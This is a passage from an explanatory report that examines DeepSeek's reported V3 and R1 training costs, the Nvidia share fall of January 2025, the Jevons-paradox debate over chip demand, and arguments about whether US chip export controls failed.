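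Zhao and colleagues later published measurements consistent with these figures. They recorded 385 trillion operations a second per chip and 273 billion tokens a day across the cluster. At that rate, processing 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours. Their per-chip figure is higher than 340 trillion because they also counted the work of comparing tokens with one another, which the six-operation rule ignores.

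Epoch AI did the same calculation soon after R1's release and found no evidence that DeepSeek was understating its costs. It estimated that the chips ran at 23% of their peak 8-bit speed, assuming a slower version of the H800 than DeepSeek seems to have used. Its analyst thought the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design, and attributed this to the traffic between experts. If all of that traffic had crossed the slower InfiniBand network, sending tokens to their experts would have taken about 11 days. Sending the results back, and repeating both steps when the model updates its weights, could have pushed the total past the 55 days that pretraining lasted. DeepSeek's scheduling and routing methods prevented this.

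A common reason for disbelief was that Meta had used about twice as much compute to train Llama 3 70B, a much smaller model that scored well below V3. Epoch AI attributed the difference to V3's newer and more efficient design, and possibly to better data.

Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, later used general formulas for the cost of training to predict that V3 would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. The predicted cost was only $2.9 million because Press assumed that a chip costs $10,000 a year, or about $1.14 an hour.

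The match in hours is weaker evidence than it looks because two of Press's choices partly cancel out. Press counted a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, which lowers the total. Press also assumed that DeepSeek did most of the training on passages of 32,000 tokens, which raises the total, but DeepSeek used passages that long only in the brief stage after pretraining.

None of these checks can confirm how much text DeepSeek used. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei noted that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of training tokens, although he accepted the $6 million figure for the sake of argument. Training V3 on twice as much text in the reported time would have required each chip to run at twice the speed that Zhao and colleagues measured. But if DeepSeek had understated both the tokens and the hours by the same proportion, none of the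 checks above would have detected it.

Doubts about which chips DeepSeek used matter little here, because the H800 and the H100 have the same processing power. Training on a secret cluster of H100s might have been somewhat faster, but it would have required just as many calculations.

The reported $294,000 training cost for R1 is harder to check, but it does not look too low. Before DeepSeek disclosed it, Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million. Epoch AI assumed 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question, and warned that the number of questions was its largest uncertainty. The revised R1 paper gave 10,400 steps for R1-Zero, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That is about 5 million answers in total, compared with more than 500 million in Epoch AI's estimate.

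Training R1 took a hundredth as many answers as Epoch AI had assumed, but still cost nearly a third of Epoch's estimate. R1-Zero's answers grew longer than the 4,000 tokens Epoch had assumed, but length alone cannot explain the difference. DeepSeek's chips must also have done much less calculation per hour than in pretraining, which is plausible because a model writes its answers one token at a time.

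In *DeepSeek Debates*, an article for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued instead that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of the first version of the paper, in January, because the number would show that it had more chips than it acknowledged. The figures DeepSeek later gave, 512 chips for less than two weeks in total, do not support that suspicion.

### What the final run leaves out

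Gavin Baker, an investor quoted by McKenna, called the $6 million price tag for R1 wildly misleading. He said a laboratory could train a model of R1's quality for that sum only if it had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research and had access to much larger computing clusters.

DeepSeek's papers mention some of the work missing from its cost figures. The R1 team first experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s and did not say what this cost. Its cost table also omits the failed attempts at reinforcement learning on small models and the long run on a Qwen model that the team used to test distillation. The largest omission is probably the research behind V3. Patel and colleagues wrote that the compressed attention cache alone took a team several months and many GPU-hours of experiments to develop.

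Pricing only the hours of the final run also leaves out what the chips cost the rest of the time. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 H800s would cost $175 million a year, about 30 times as much as training V3 and R1 combined.

Patel and colleagues estimated how many chips DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, could use in total, and what it cost to buy and run the servers. They believed the two companies had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. About 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s, and DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. They were most confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

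These estimates are hard to check. Patel and colleagues referred readers to SemiAnalysis's own market model for details of the chip count. They did not say how they knew what DeepSeek owned, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the total.

Even if the count is correct, $1.6 billion overstates R1's cost. High-Flyer used some of the chips for trading, and DeepSeek used others to serve customers and could train later models on those chips. The count includes only 20,000 H800s and H100s, so most of the remaining 30,000 chips were presumably H20s, which are poorly suited to training. Some of the H20s may still have been on order in January 2025, too late to help with V3 or R1. V3's pretraining used about 4% of the supposed 50,000 chips.

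Developing R1 therefore cost somewhere between $6 million and $2.5 billion, the sum of SemiAnalysis's two estimates. Nobody has published a careful figure. Baker gave no breakdown for "hundreds of millions", but a year or two of experiments on several thousand chips would cost about that much. Salaries would add less. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 and reported offers of more than $1.3 million for promising candidates. Even if every employee had earned $1.3 million, which is very unlikely, the payroll would have been under $200 million a year.

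### How 50,000 Hopper chips became 50,000 H100s

The estimate of 50,000 chips changed as people repeated it. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, an American supplier of data to AI developers, told CNBC in the week of R1's release that DeepSeek had "about 50,000 H100s" but could not talk about them because of the export controls. He presented this as his understanding and gave no evidence. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview.

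Amodei also spoke of 50,000 H100s in some interviews. He corrected himself in a footnote to his essay, explaining that he had taken "Hopper" to mean the H100, the best-known chip of that generation, when the reports described a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. He attributed that breakdown to SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues also objected in their 31 January article that 50,000 Hopper chips were "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed".

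Amodei thought the correction changed little, but it affects both how many of the chips were illicit and how much computing power DeepSeek had. Nvidia could never sell H100s to China without a licence, so if Wang was right, DeepSeek's whole fleet was illicit. By SemiAnalysis's account, most of the chips were models that Nvidia had been free to sell there, and only the 10,000 H100s, whose existence Nvidia disputed, raised a question of smuggling. A fleet mostly of H20s would also be much less useful for training than the same number of H100s.

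This second point weakens an argument Amodei based on the figure. He estimated that 50,000 Hopper chips cost about $1 billion and guessed that the major American AI companies had only two or three times as many. He concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American laboratories, though he acknowledged that he could not be certain of the chip count. If the count was right, DeepSeek was well funded, but treating all Hopper chips as equal understates the American advantage in computing power.

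### The cost of American models

DeepSeek's final-run cost can fairly be compared only with the final-run costs of American models, few of which are public. The best documented of these models is Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024. Willison noted that Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train it on 15 trillion tokens, about 11 times as many hours as V3 took for almost the same amount of text. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama's training would have cost about $62 million.

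Nearly all of this gap comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which needs only about a tenth as many calculations per token. DeepSeek's other engineering did not make its chips much more productive per hour than Meta's.

The closest comparison in ability is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei wrote that it cost "a few $10M's to train" and that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. If he meant $20 million to $40 million, V3 cost between a seventh and a quarter as much. The ratio is rough because he gave no exact figure and did not say how Anthropic had priced its chips. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, while DeepSeek trained V3 at the end of 2024, and he argued that normal progress over that time accounted for the saving.

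Amodei mainly disputed the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Those billions cover everything the companies spend, including research, salaries and chips for later models. The comparable figure would be SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek's whole fleet of chips. Patel and colleagues made the same point about Anthropic, which would not have needed to raise billions from Google and Amazon if training Sonnet had been its only large expense.

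OpenAI has published no detailed training costs. The Reuters story on R1's $294,000 compared that sum with a 2023 statement by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. The comparison is poor because Altman was talking about building a foundation model, for which V3's $5.6 million is the closer equivalent. His phrase may also cover more than a single run, and he made the remark more than a year before o1 existed. McKenna's range of 3% to 5% implies that o1 cost between $120 million and $200 million, but OpenAI has not confirmed those figures.

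The prices the two companies charged do not show what training cost either. Epoch AI thought R1 was much cheaper to use than o1 mostly because OpenAI took a large profit and DeepSeek took very little. Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek was selling R1 at cost to gain customers, and noted that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking, a reasoning model released a month before R1, was cheaper still.

Press's formulas, which apply the same assumptions to every model, give a training cost of $20 million to $100 million for the leading models of 2025, or 7 to 34 times the $2.9 million they give for V3. But those models were larger, newer and more capable than V3, so the ratio does not show how much more an American company would have paid for a model of V3's quality.

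| Figure | Source | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | V3's final training, at $2 per GPU-hour | Earlier research and experiments, staff, purchase of chips |
| $294,000 | *DeepSeek-R1* | R1-Zero, data creation and R1, at $2 per GPU-hour | V3's training, trials on smaller models, staff, purchase of chips |
| $5.87 million | Sum of the two figures above | Final-run cost of R1, including V3 | Earlier research and experiments, staff, purchase of chips |
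| $2.9 million | Press | Predicted cost of training V3, at about $1.14 per GPU-hour | R1's reinforcement learning, research, staff, full operating costs |
| More than $500 million | Patel and colleagues | Hardware DeepSeek had bought over its history | Staff and operating costs |
| $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate | Patel and colleagues | All servers that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared, for every use | Any separate figure for R1 |
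| About $1 billion | Amodei | 50,000 Hopper chips | Operating costs and staff |
| "A few $10M's" | Amodei | Training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's other research, staff and chips |
| About $62 million | GPU-hours from Willison, priced at $2 | Training of Llama 3.1 405B | Meta's earlier research, staff, purchase of chips |
| "Much more" than $100 million | Altman, quoted by CTV News | OpenAI's "foundational model training" up to 2023 | Unclear, and o1 did not yet exist |

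## The stock-market fall of 27 January 2025

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%, and the company lost $593 billion in market value. The Reuters report *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) called it the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, more than double the previous record, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. R1 had been out for a week by then, and the V3 cost figure that alarmed investors was a month old.

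### From 20 to 31 January

US stock exchanges were closed on Monday 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1. Machine-learning specialists noticed the model immediately, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), but public attention peaked a week later. Zhao (2025) showed in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* that American Google searches for "DeepSeek" jumped on the release date and kept climbing until 28 January.

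AI shares rose sharply on Wednesday 22 January, after President Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture that he said would invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure.

Talk of DeepSeek's low costs spread over the weekend, and by Sunday its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The same day, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 the "Sputnik moment" of AI, after the Soviet satellite that started the space race. The comparison was loose, because the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, while DeepSeek had matched a kind of model OpenAI already sold. Andreessen also called R1 "a profound gift to the world" because anyone could use it.

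The selling began in Asia on Monday and moved through Europe to the United States. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 3.1%, and an index of semiconductor shares fell about 9%, its biggest drop since March 2020. Good (2025) reported for S&P Global that the S&P 500, a broader index, lost 1.5%, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which contains fewer technology companies, gained about 0.7%. The figures in the table are from Reuters, except those for Digital Realty, which are from Bisnow, a property news site, and those for Apple, which are from Morningstar's *AI stock rout*.

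| Company | Business | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Equipment for data centres | −29.9% |
| Vistra | Electricity generation | −28.3% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity generation | −20.8% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −17.0% |
| Oracle | Cloud computing, Stargate partner | −13.8% |
| Digital Realty | Data-centre property | −8.7% |
| Alphabet | Google's parent company | −4.2% |
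| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing, OpenAI backer | −2.1% |
| Apple | Phones and computers | +3.3% |

That day, Trump said DeepSeek should be a "wakeup call" and could be a positive development. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reports that Nvidia called R1 an "excellent AI advancement". The article's estimate of Nvidia's loss in market value was slightly lower than Reuters's.

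The recovery on Tuesday was partial. Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025) reported that Nvidia was only 2% higher at one point in choppy trading. The stock closed almost 9% up at about $129, compared with nearly $143 before the fall. Some power companies also regained part of their losses.

OpenAI suggested on 29 January that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". Two days later, OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) described the release as a response to R1 and noted that OpenAI had also cut its prices twice in recent days. o3-mini came out eleven days after R1, which is too short a time to develop a new model, so R1 could have influenced its timing and price but hardly the model itself.

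### Why investors reacted late

Share prices usually respond to important public news within hours. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at the Bank of Italy, attributed the delay between R1's release and the fall to the time it took for figures on the app's use and outside analyses of R1 to circulate. Until then, investors had to rely mostly on DeepSeek's own claims about what the model could do. But the app's popularity was not evidence about training costs, so it probably mattered mainly because it drew attention.

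Lack of information can't fully explain the delay. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) noted with some surprise that *The Economist* had already published a briefing on DeepSeek's low costs before the market fell. But V3 was a cheap model that lacked o1's reasoning ability. Its cost meant more after R1 appeared, because R1 suggested that a company could match o1 on a similar budget. Journalists had also begun to cite the $6 million figure as the cost of R1 itself.

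High share prices made the reaction larger. Nvidia's shares had risen about 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, and before the fall they traded at 56 times earnings. At such a price, most of a share's value comes from profits investors expect years ahead, so a modest cut in expected growth can lower the share price a great deal.

The companies that lost most were those that expected to supply AI data centres with chips, equipment or electricity. Other news could have contributed to the fall, including companies' quarterly results, the recent change of president and discussion of his tariffs, but none of it fits this pattern well. Tariffs threatened Apple, which made most of its phones in China, more than they threatened American power stations, yet Apple rose while the power companies fell by a fifth or more. Interest rates on US government bonds also fell that day, which normally helps companies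 whose profits lie far in the future.

### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

New AI models had usually been good news for these companies. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases by American developers and DeepSeek, and found that, on average, the shares most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed in the days around a release. R1 was different because of its reported cost. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that it could reduce demand for chips, power and large data centres. Analysts at the bank Evercore ISI expected the big American technology companies to copy DeepSeek's published methods and so need less electricity, according to Reuters' *US power stocks plummet as DeepSeek raises data center demand doubts* (2025).

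Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, gave the best-known reply. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote on the day of the fall, predicting that use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient, Fortune (2025) reported. The economist William Stanley Jevons had observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found many new uses for the cheaper power. People assumed that economical use of fuel would reduce consumption, he wrote, but "the very contrary is the truth." Pat Gelsinger, the former head of the chipmaker Intel, made the same argument about computing and said "the markets are getting it wrong", according to another Fortune (2025) article. Nadella had an interest in the argument, since Microsoft buys chips and sells AI services, and cheaper AI could help it even if it hurt Nvidia.

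Which side is right depends on how much demand grows when prices fall. Suppose a company uses 1,000 chips to provide 100 million AI answers a day. A new method then cuts the chip time per answer to a tenth, and the company cuts its price by the same proportion. It now needs only 100 chips to provide those 100 million answers. It needs all 1,000 again if customers ask for a billion answers a day, and more chips if they ask for more than that.

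Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity *e* stays constant and the method makes each chip *g* times as productive, then:

chips needed afterwards ÷ chips needed before = g^(e − 1)

With *g* = 10, three values of *e* give these results:

| Elasticity | Answers a day | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
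| 0.7 | About 500 million | About 500 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 million | 1,000 |
| 1.3 | About 2,000 million | About 2,000 |

Jevons's result therefore requires an elasticity above 1. The elasticity must be higher still if the company keeps some of the savings as profit. If it cuts its price only to a fifth of what it was, use must still rise tenfold to keep all 1,000 chips busy, which requires an elasticity of about 1.43. The Kent Clark Center thought it "at best, questionable" that demand for AI would respond strongly enough.

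Demand for training chips depends less on how customers respond to price. A developer that learns to train the same model with a tenth of the chips can still use all its chips to train a better one. Cheaper training leads it to buy fewer chips only if it decides that a better model isn't worth the money.

Even if Jevons's argument held for AI, the fall in Nvidia's share price could still have been justified, because the price already included years of expected growth. If investors had expected the company in the example to need 3,000 chips next year and now expected 2,000, they should have paid less for Nvidia's shares, even though the company's chip use would still double. But investors should already have expected AI to become cheaper every year, so only DeepSeek's savings beyond that trend were news.

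Some of the arguments against selling were weak. Daniel Morgan, a portfolio manager at Synovus Trust, which owned almost a million Nvidia shares, called the fall an overreaction because he thought DeepSeek's model was for phones and personal computers and would not compete for data-centre chips. People did use the app on their phones, but the full model ran on servers in data centres, so DeepSeek's popularity created some demand for AI chips. That demand was a better reason than Morgan's for thinking the fall was an overreaction.

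Analysts at Evercore calculated that the selling had wiped out everything power companies' shares had gained from the prospect of AI data centres. But they also said that faster adoption of cheaper AI could still support higher demand for power.

### Event studies

A share price may fall on a given day for several reasons. An event study is meant to isolate the effect of one event by estimating what the share's return would have been without it and subtracting that estimate from the actual return. The difference is called the abnormal return.

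Zhao used this method to study which other companies gained or lost from DeepSeek's release. The main sample contained 3,474 US companies and excluded AI developers and makers of computers and chips. Zhao predicted each company's return from the return on the whole market and the differences in returns between small and large companies and between companies with low and high share prices relative to their assets. Zhao then added up the abnormal returns over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January.

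Zhao counted a company as exposed to generative AI if anyone mentioned the technology on its calls with investors in 2023 or 2024. The 733 exposed companies gained 1.2% relative to the others, or about $200 billion in total, a third of what Nvidia lost in one day. The gain was larger among companies that were short of money and among those with reasons to keep their data private. Both kinds of company stood to benefit from a free model they could run on their own machines.

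A separate group combined seven large technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple, with companies in the computer and electronics industries. The group's average abnormal return was −4.6%. A small electronics maker has the same weight in this average as Nvidia, so it is a poor guide to the total value lost.

Zhao also tested whether tariffs could explain the gains by repeating the analysis with companies that had discussed tariffs in place of those that had discussed AI, and found no significant effect. However, all the companies experienced the event in the same week, and similar companies' shares tend to move together, so the sample contains less independent evidence than 3,474 companies would suggest. *Silicon Disruption* (2025), a smaller event study from New York University, also found a significant negative reaction among US semiconductor shares.

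### Chip demand after the fall

Demand for chips did not fall as the sellers had forecast. Taboga put Nvidia's revenue at $44 billion for the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion for the same months a year later. The Next Web reported that by July 2026 the largest cloud companies were spending about $700 billion on AI, more than the total Trump had announced for Stargate.

Nvidia's market value also recovered. The company was worth about $2.9 trillion at the close on 27 January 2025, based on Reuters's figures. A year later it was worth nearly $5 trillion, according to Fintool (2026), a financial data company. An investor who bought at that close and held for the year would have gained about 70%.

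Taboga called this "Jevons paradox in practice". Use of AI certainly grew. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of closed models from the four leading US developers rose almost fortyfold, although their share fell from 64% to 23%.

But lower prices were only one reason for this growth. Models also became much more capable over those eighteen months, and developers increasingly used them as agents that work through long tasks and consume many more tokens. Demand for chips might have grown just as much without DeepSeek. The figures show that efficiency did not reduce total demand, but not how much of the growth came from lower prices.

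### The reaction to Kimi K3

Investors faced a similar shock in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model close to the best American ones. This time they reacted at once. Taboga compared share prices around the two releases without adjusting for other news.

| | R1: 24 to 27 January 2025 | Kimi K3: 15 to 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
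| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| US semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

The main US indexes fell by almost the same amount after K3 as after R1, but different companies lost the most. After K3, the biggest losers were MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese AI developers that also released open models. Taboga attributes this to price. R1 had been far cheaper to use than o1, whereas Moonshot charged roughly half as much for K3 as OpenAI did for its leading model, and several slightly weaker models were cheaper than K3. Investors therefore had little reason to think that AI would need fewer chips. But Zhipu and MiniMax now had a strong new competitor and, unlike Alibaba, no large businesses outside AI to fall back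 on.

Shares in some Chinese chipmakers rose. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation gained as much as 5.4% the following Monday because investors expected that more competition among AI developers would increase spending on infrastructure, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026).

The comparison is rough because there was much more competing news in July. The Next Web listed weak results from Netflix and the chipmaker TSMC, the war with Iran and fears about interest rates, and chip shares were already falling before K3 appeared. Some of Nvidia's 4.6% fall would probably have happened without K3, so the contrast with its 17% fall in 2025 is even greater.

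### Share prices and the American lead

Nvidia's share price reflects the profits that investors expect the company to earn from selling chips. Those profits depend on how many chips the world's AI developers buy and at what price, whichever country has the best model. The fall of January 2025 was therefore not a verdict on American leadership in AI, although many commentators treated it as one.

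Share prices gave little direct evidence about the companies whose models gave the United States its lead. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded. Alphabet, which develops its own leading models, fell a quarter as much as Nvidia in percentage terms, and Meta, which had the most prominent American open models, rose. Both companies' share prices mostly reflected advertising and other businesses.

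Investors would have had the same reason to sell Nvidia if an American start-up had released the same model with the same reported cost. If a Chinese company had instead overtaken OpenAI by lawfully buying a hundred thousand Nvidia chips, the American lead would have disappeared, but Nvidia's shares might well have risen.

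## The case that R1 showed the export controls failing

R1 convinced many people that the export controls had failed, but they meant different things by failure. Some meant that a Chinese company had reached the frontier despite the controls. Others thought the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Nvidia mainly complained that it was losing sales while China built up its own chip industry. Some critics argued that published methods and open weights spread too fast for any chip rule to preserve a lead.

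People often conflated these claims, although each needs different evidence and some contradict others. For example, if the controls never restricted Chinese developers, they could not have forced those developers to economise.

### Reaching the frontier despite the controls

Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told the news agency AFP that the controls were "ineffective at preventing other countries from developing frontier models", according to Daily Sabah's *DeepSeek's 'Sputnik moment' reveals holes in US chip controls* (2025). This criticism is strongest when the controls are judged against the US government's stated aim. In October 2023, officials said they wanted to deny China the means to train frontier models with military uses. Fifteen months later, R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, only four months after OpenAI first released a version of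 o1.

Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, thought it was too early to call the controls a failure. Thibaut noted that Chinese data centres were still running tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions (*What DeepSeek’s breakthrough says (and doesn’t say) about the ‘AI race’*, 2025). Chinese researchers expected to feel the real effect a couple of years later, when they needed to upgrade. Thibaut compared R1 to a Huawei phone that had alarmed Washington in 2023 because the controls should have made its chip impossible to produce. Chinese companies had stockpiled the Dutch machines needed to make it before the restrictions began.

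This reply explains R1 well. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, so R1 is weak evidence about the stricter rule that followed. It is evidence against the original 2022 rule, but officials had already abandoned that rule for the stricter one.

Thibaut's argument also amounts to a forecast, and officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security made a similar one. According to Rhodium Group, they expected the controls to matter more as American data centres filled with Blackwell chips, Nvidia's successor to the Hopper generation. Rhodium expected Blackwell to dominate outside China by 2026. If Chinese developers were still keeping pace after that, old stockpiles of chips would no longer be a good explanation.

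R1 alone could not show how much the controls had slowed China, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unrestricted chips. Ding claimed that the controls could not prevent a Chinese frontier model. Sullivan's stated aim in 2022 was to keep as large a lead as possible, and the controls could serve that aim by delaying China even if they did not prevent such a model.

### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

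Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the market fall, went further and argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because "scarcity fosters innovation." American companies had so much computing power that they felt little pressure to use it well. Chinese engineers knew they could not succeed by using more of the best chips, so they looked for more efficient ways to train models. The argument's most worrying prediction for Washington was that China would inevitably learn to make leading chips of its own, and would then have plentiful computing power as well as the efficient methods it had developed while chips were scarce.

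The article made its argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate, and the figures for the final training run have held up well. The Brookings Institution disclosed that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft give it money, and said that donations had not influenced the article. The four companies compete with Chinese AI developers, but their interest in chip exports is less direct than Nvidia's.

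The main counterargument came from Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who told AFP that V3's training cost was competitive but within historical trends, since AI models had always become cheaper to train. Deciding between the two accounts would require knowing whether DeepSeek developed its methods because of the chip shortage or was working on efficiency anyway, and whether companies with plenty of chips made similar gains.

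Some of V3's engineering was clearly a response to the controls. DeepSeek avoided a standard way of dividing calculations among chips because the H800's links were too slow for it. But such workarounds mainly recovered performance that the H800 had lost, and a company with H100s would have needed them less. V3's mixture of experts and compressed attention cache did the most to make it cheap, and they reduce the computation or memory needed on any chip.

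DeepSeek had already used both designs in V2, in May 2024. In the July 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said the compressed cache began when a young researcher studied how attention mechanisms had evolved and thought of designing an alternative. A team then spent months making it work. This sounds more like curiosity and patient management than a reaction to a shortage, but Liang also said DeepSeek studied new designs to build stronger models with limited resources. V2 came out 19 months after the October 2022 controls, so the timing doesn't settle whether the designs were a response to them.

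The rest of the Chinese industry is a problem for the Brookings argument. Every Chinese developer faced the same controls, yet Liang's interviewer said that most had copied the design of Meta's Llama models. In the same interview, 21 months after the controls began, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers still needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones. If scarcity reliably produced efficiency, the Chinese developers should have been ahead by then, or at least closer.

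Liang also thought Llama's design was two generations behind the international frontier in efficiency. Llama 3.1 took about 11 times as many GPU-hours to train as V3, but if Liang was right, comparing the two exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage over the best American laboratories.

A better comparison is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost perhaps 3.6 to 7.2 times as much to train as V3. Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months before Amodei wrote his essay, and Epoch AI's trend of a threefold gain each year implies that costs would fall by a factor of 2.3 to 3 in that time. That leaves a factor of 1.2 to 3 for everything else, which could include scarcity, DeepSeek's skill and Claude's better performance on some tasks.

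Selling below cost does not fully explain R1's low price. Rhodium pointed out that Nebius, a cloud company outside China, charged $2.40 per million output tokens for R1, only slightly more than DeepSeek's $2.19. But American developers were also finding ways to make reasoning models cheaper. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking was cheaper than R1, although Google had no shortage of chips.

Even if scarcity did make DeepSeek more efficient, the controls backfired only if the gain was larger than the loss. Let *c* be the share of the compute a developer would have had without the controls, and *g* the improvement in efficiency that scarcity caused:

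effective compute, compared with having no controls = c × g

If a chip shortage leaves a company with a quarter of the chips it would have had but makes it twice as efficient, it has half the effective compute (0.25 × 2 = 0.5). It ends up with more effective compute only if the shortage makes it more than four times as efficient.

DeepSeek published its methods, which makes the export controls even less likely to backfire. American companies could adopt the methods and get the same improvement *g* from their much larger stock of chips. Rhodium expected them to do this and to use the savings to build bigger models rather than buy fewer chips. In the future that the Brookings article describes, China has both good methods and plentiful chips, but its American rivals would have both as well.

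Some of the advantage may be harder to copy. Liang told his interviewer that DeepSeek's protection against competitors was its team and the know-how it accumulated. Engineers who have spent years getting the most out of poor hardware may keep finding savings that others miss. The forced-innovation claim therefore plausibly describes how DeepSeek's engineers worked, but there is little evidence that the controls left China better off overall.

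### Liang Wenfeng on chips and money

Both sides often quoted Liang. When asked in July 2024 whether DeepSeek planned to raise money, he said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", in ChinaTalk's translation.

The head of DeepSeek, China's most efficient AI developer, had named chips as his main obstacle. Supporters of the controls took this as an admission that the policy was working and that tighter rules would presumably hurt more. Critics took it as proof that DeepSeek had succeeded under a real constraint. They thought R1 showed that the constraint was either too weak to matter or had pushed DeepSeek to invent ways around it.

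The remark doesn't settle which of these readings is right. Liang made it before DeepSeek released V3 or R1, and it shows that he wanted more chips, but not what he would have built with them. He was also explaining why he did not need investors, which gave him a reason to play down money. Still, if the shortage had helped DeepSeek overall, as the strongest version of the backfire claim holds, its founder probably would not have called it the problem.

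By 2026 Liang apparently needed money as well. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in its first outside funding round, and Liang put in 20 billion of it himself. In July, minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors circulated online. Zhang reported in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed them. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek had suspended a further funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online accounts of his comments to investors. His frustration suggests that the minutes were at least partly genuine, but it doesn't establish that any particular sentence is accurate.

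According to the minutes, Liang said all the differences between China and the United States in talent, models and applications resulted from the gap in computing power. He blamed China's shortage on restrictions on buying advanced chips and on lower investment. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new funding on computing.

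According to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies but got comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. On Epoch AI's trend, waiting 12 to 18 months should by itself reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3 to 5. If DeepSeek's saving was twentyfold, its own efficiency would account for the remaining factor of 4 to 7, which is more than the comparison with Claude suggests. But it's unclear from Zhang's report whether the figure covers one training run or everything the companies do with their chips, and Liang was trying to impress investors.

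In a longer extract, translated by The Low Down (2026), Liang gave his most direct support for the idea of forced innovation. He said Chinese companies had a cost advantage because American ones did not have to economise: "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability". He doubted that China had any broader structural advantage. So in 2026, as in 2024, he apparently believed that scarcity had made DeepSeek efficient but was also holding it back.

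### Nvidia's lost market

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, was the best-known critic of the controls and the one with the most obvious commercial interest. At a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, he said "the export control was a failure" (SpaceDaily, *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, 2025). Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% at the start of the Biden administration to 50%. Huang said the controls had given Chinese chip companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. A month earlier, Nvidia had announced a $5.5 billion write-down after the government began requiring licences for the chips it sold in China (Dyos, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, 2025).

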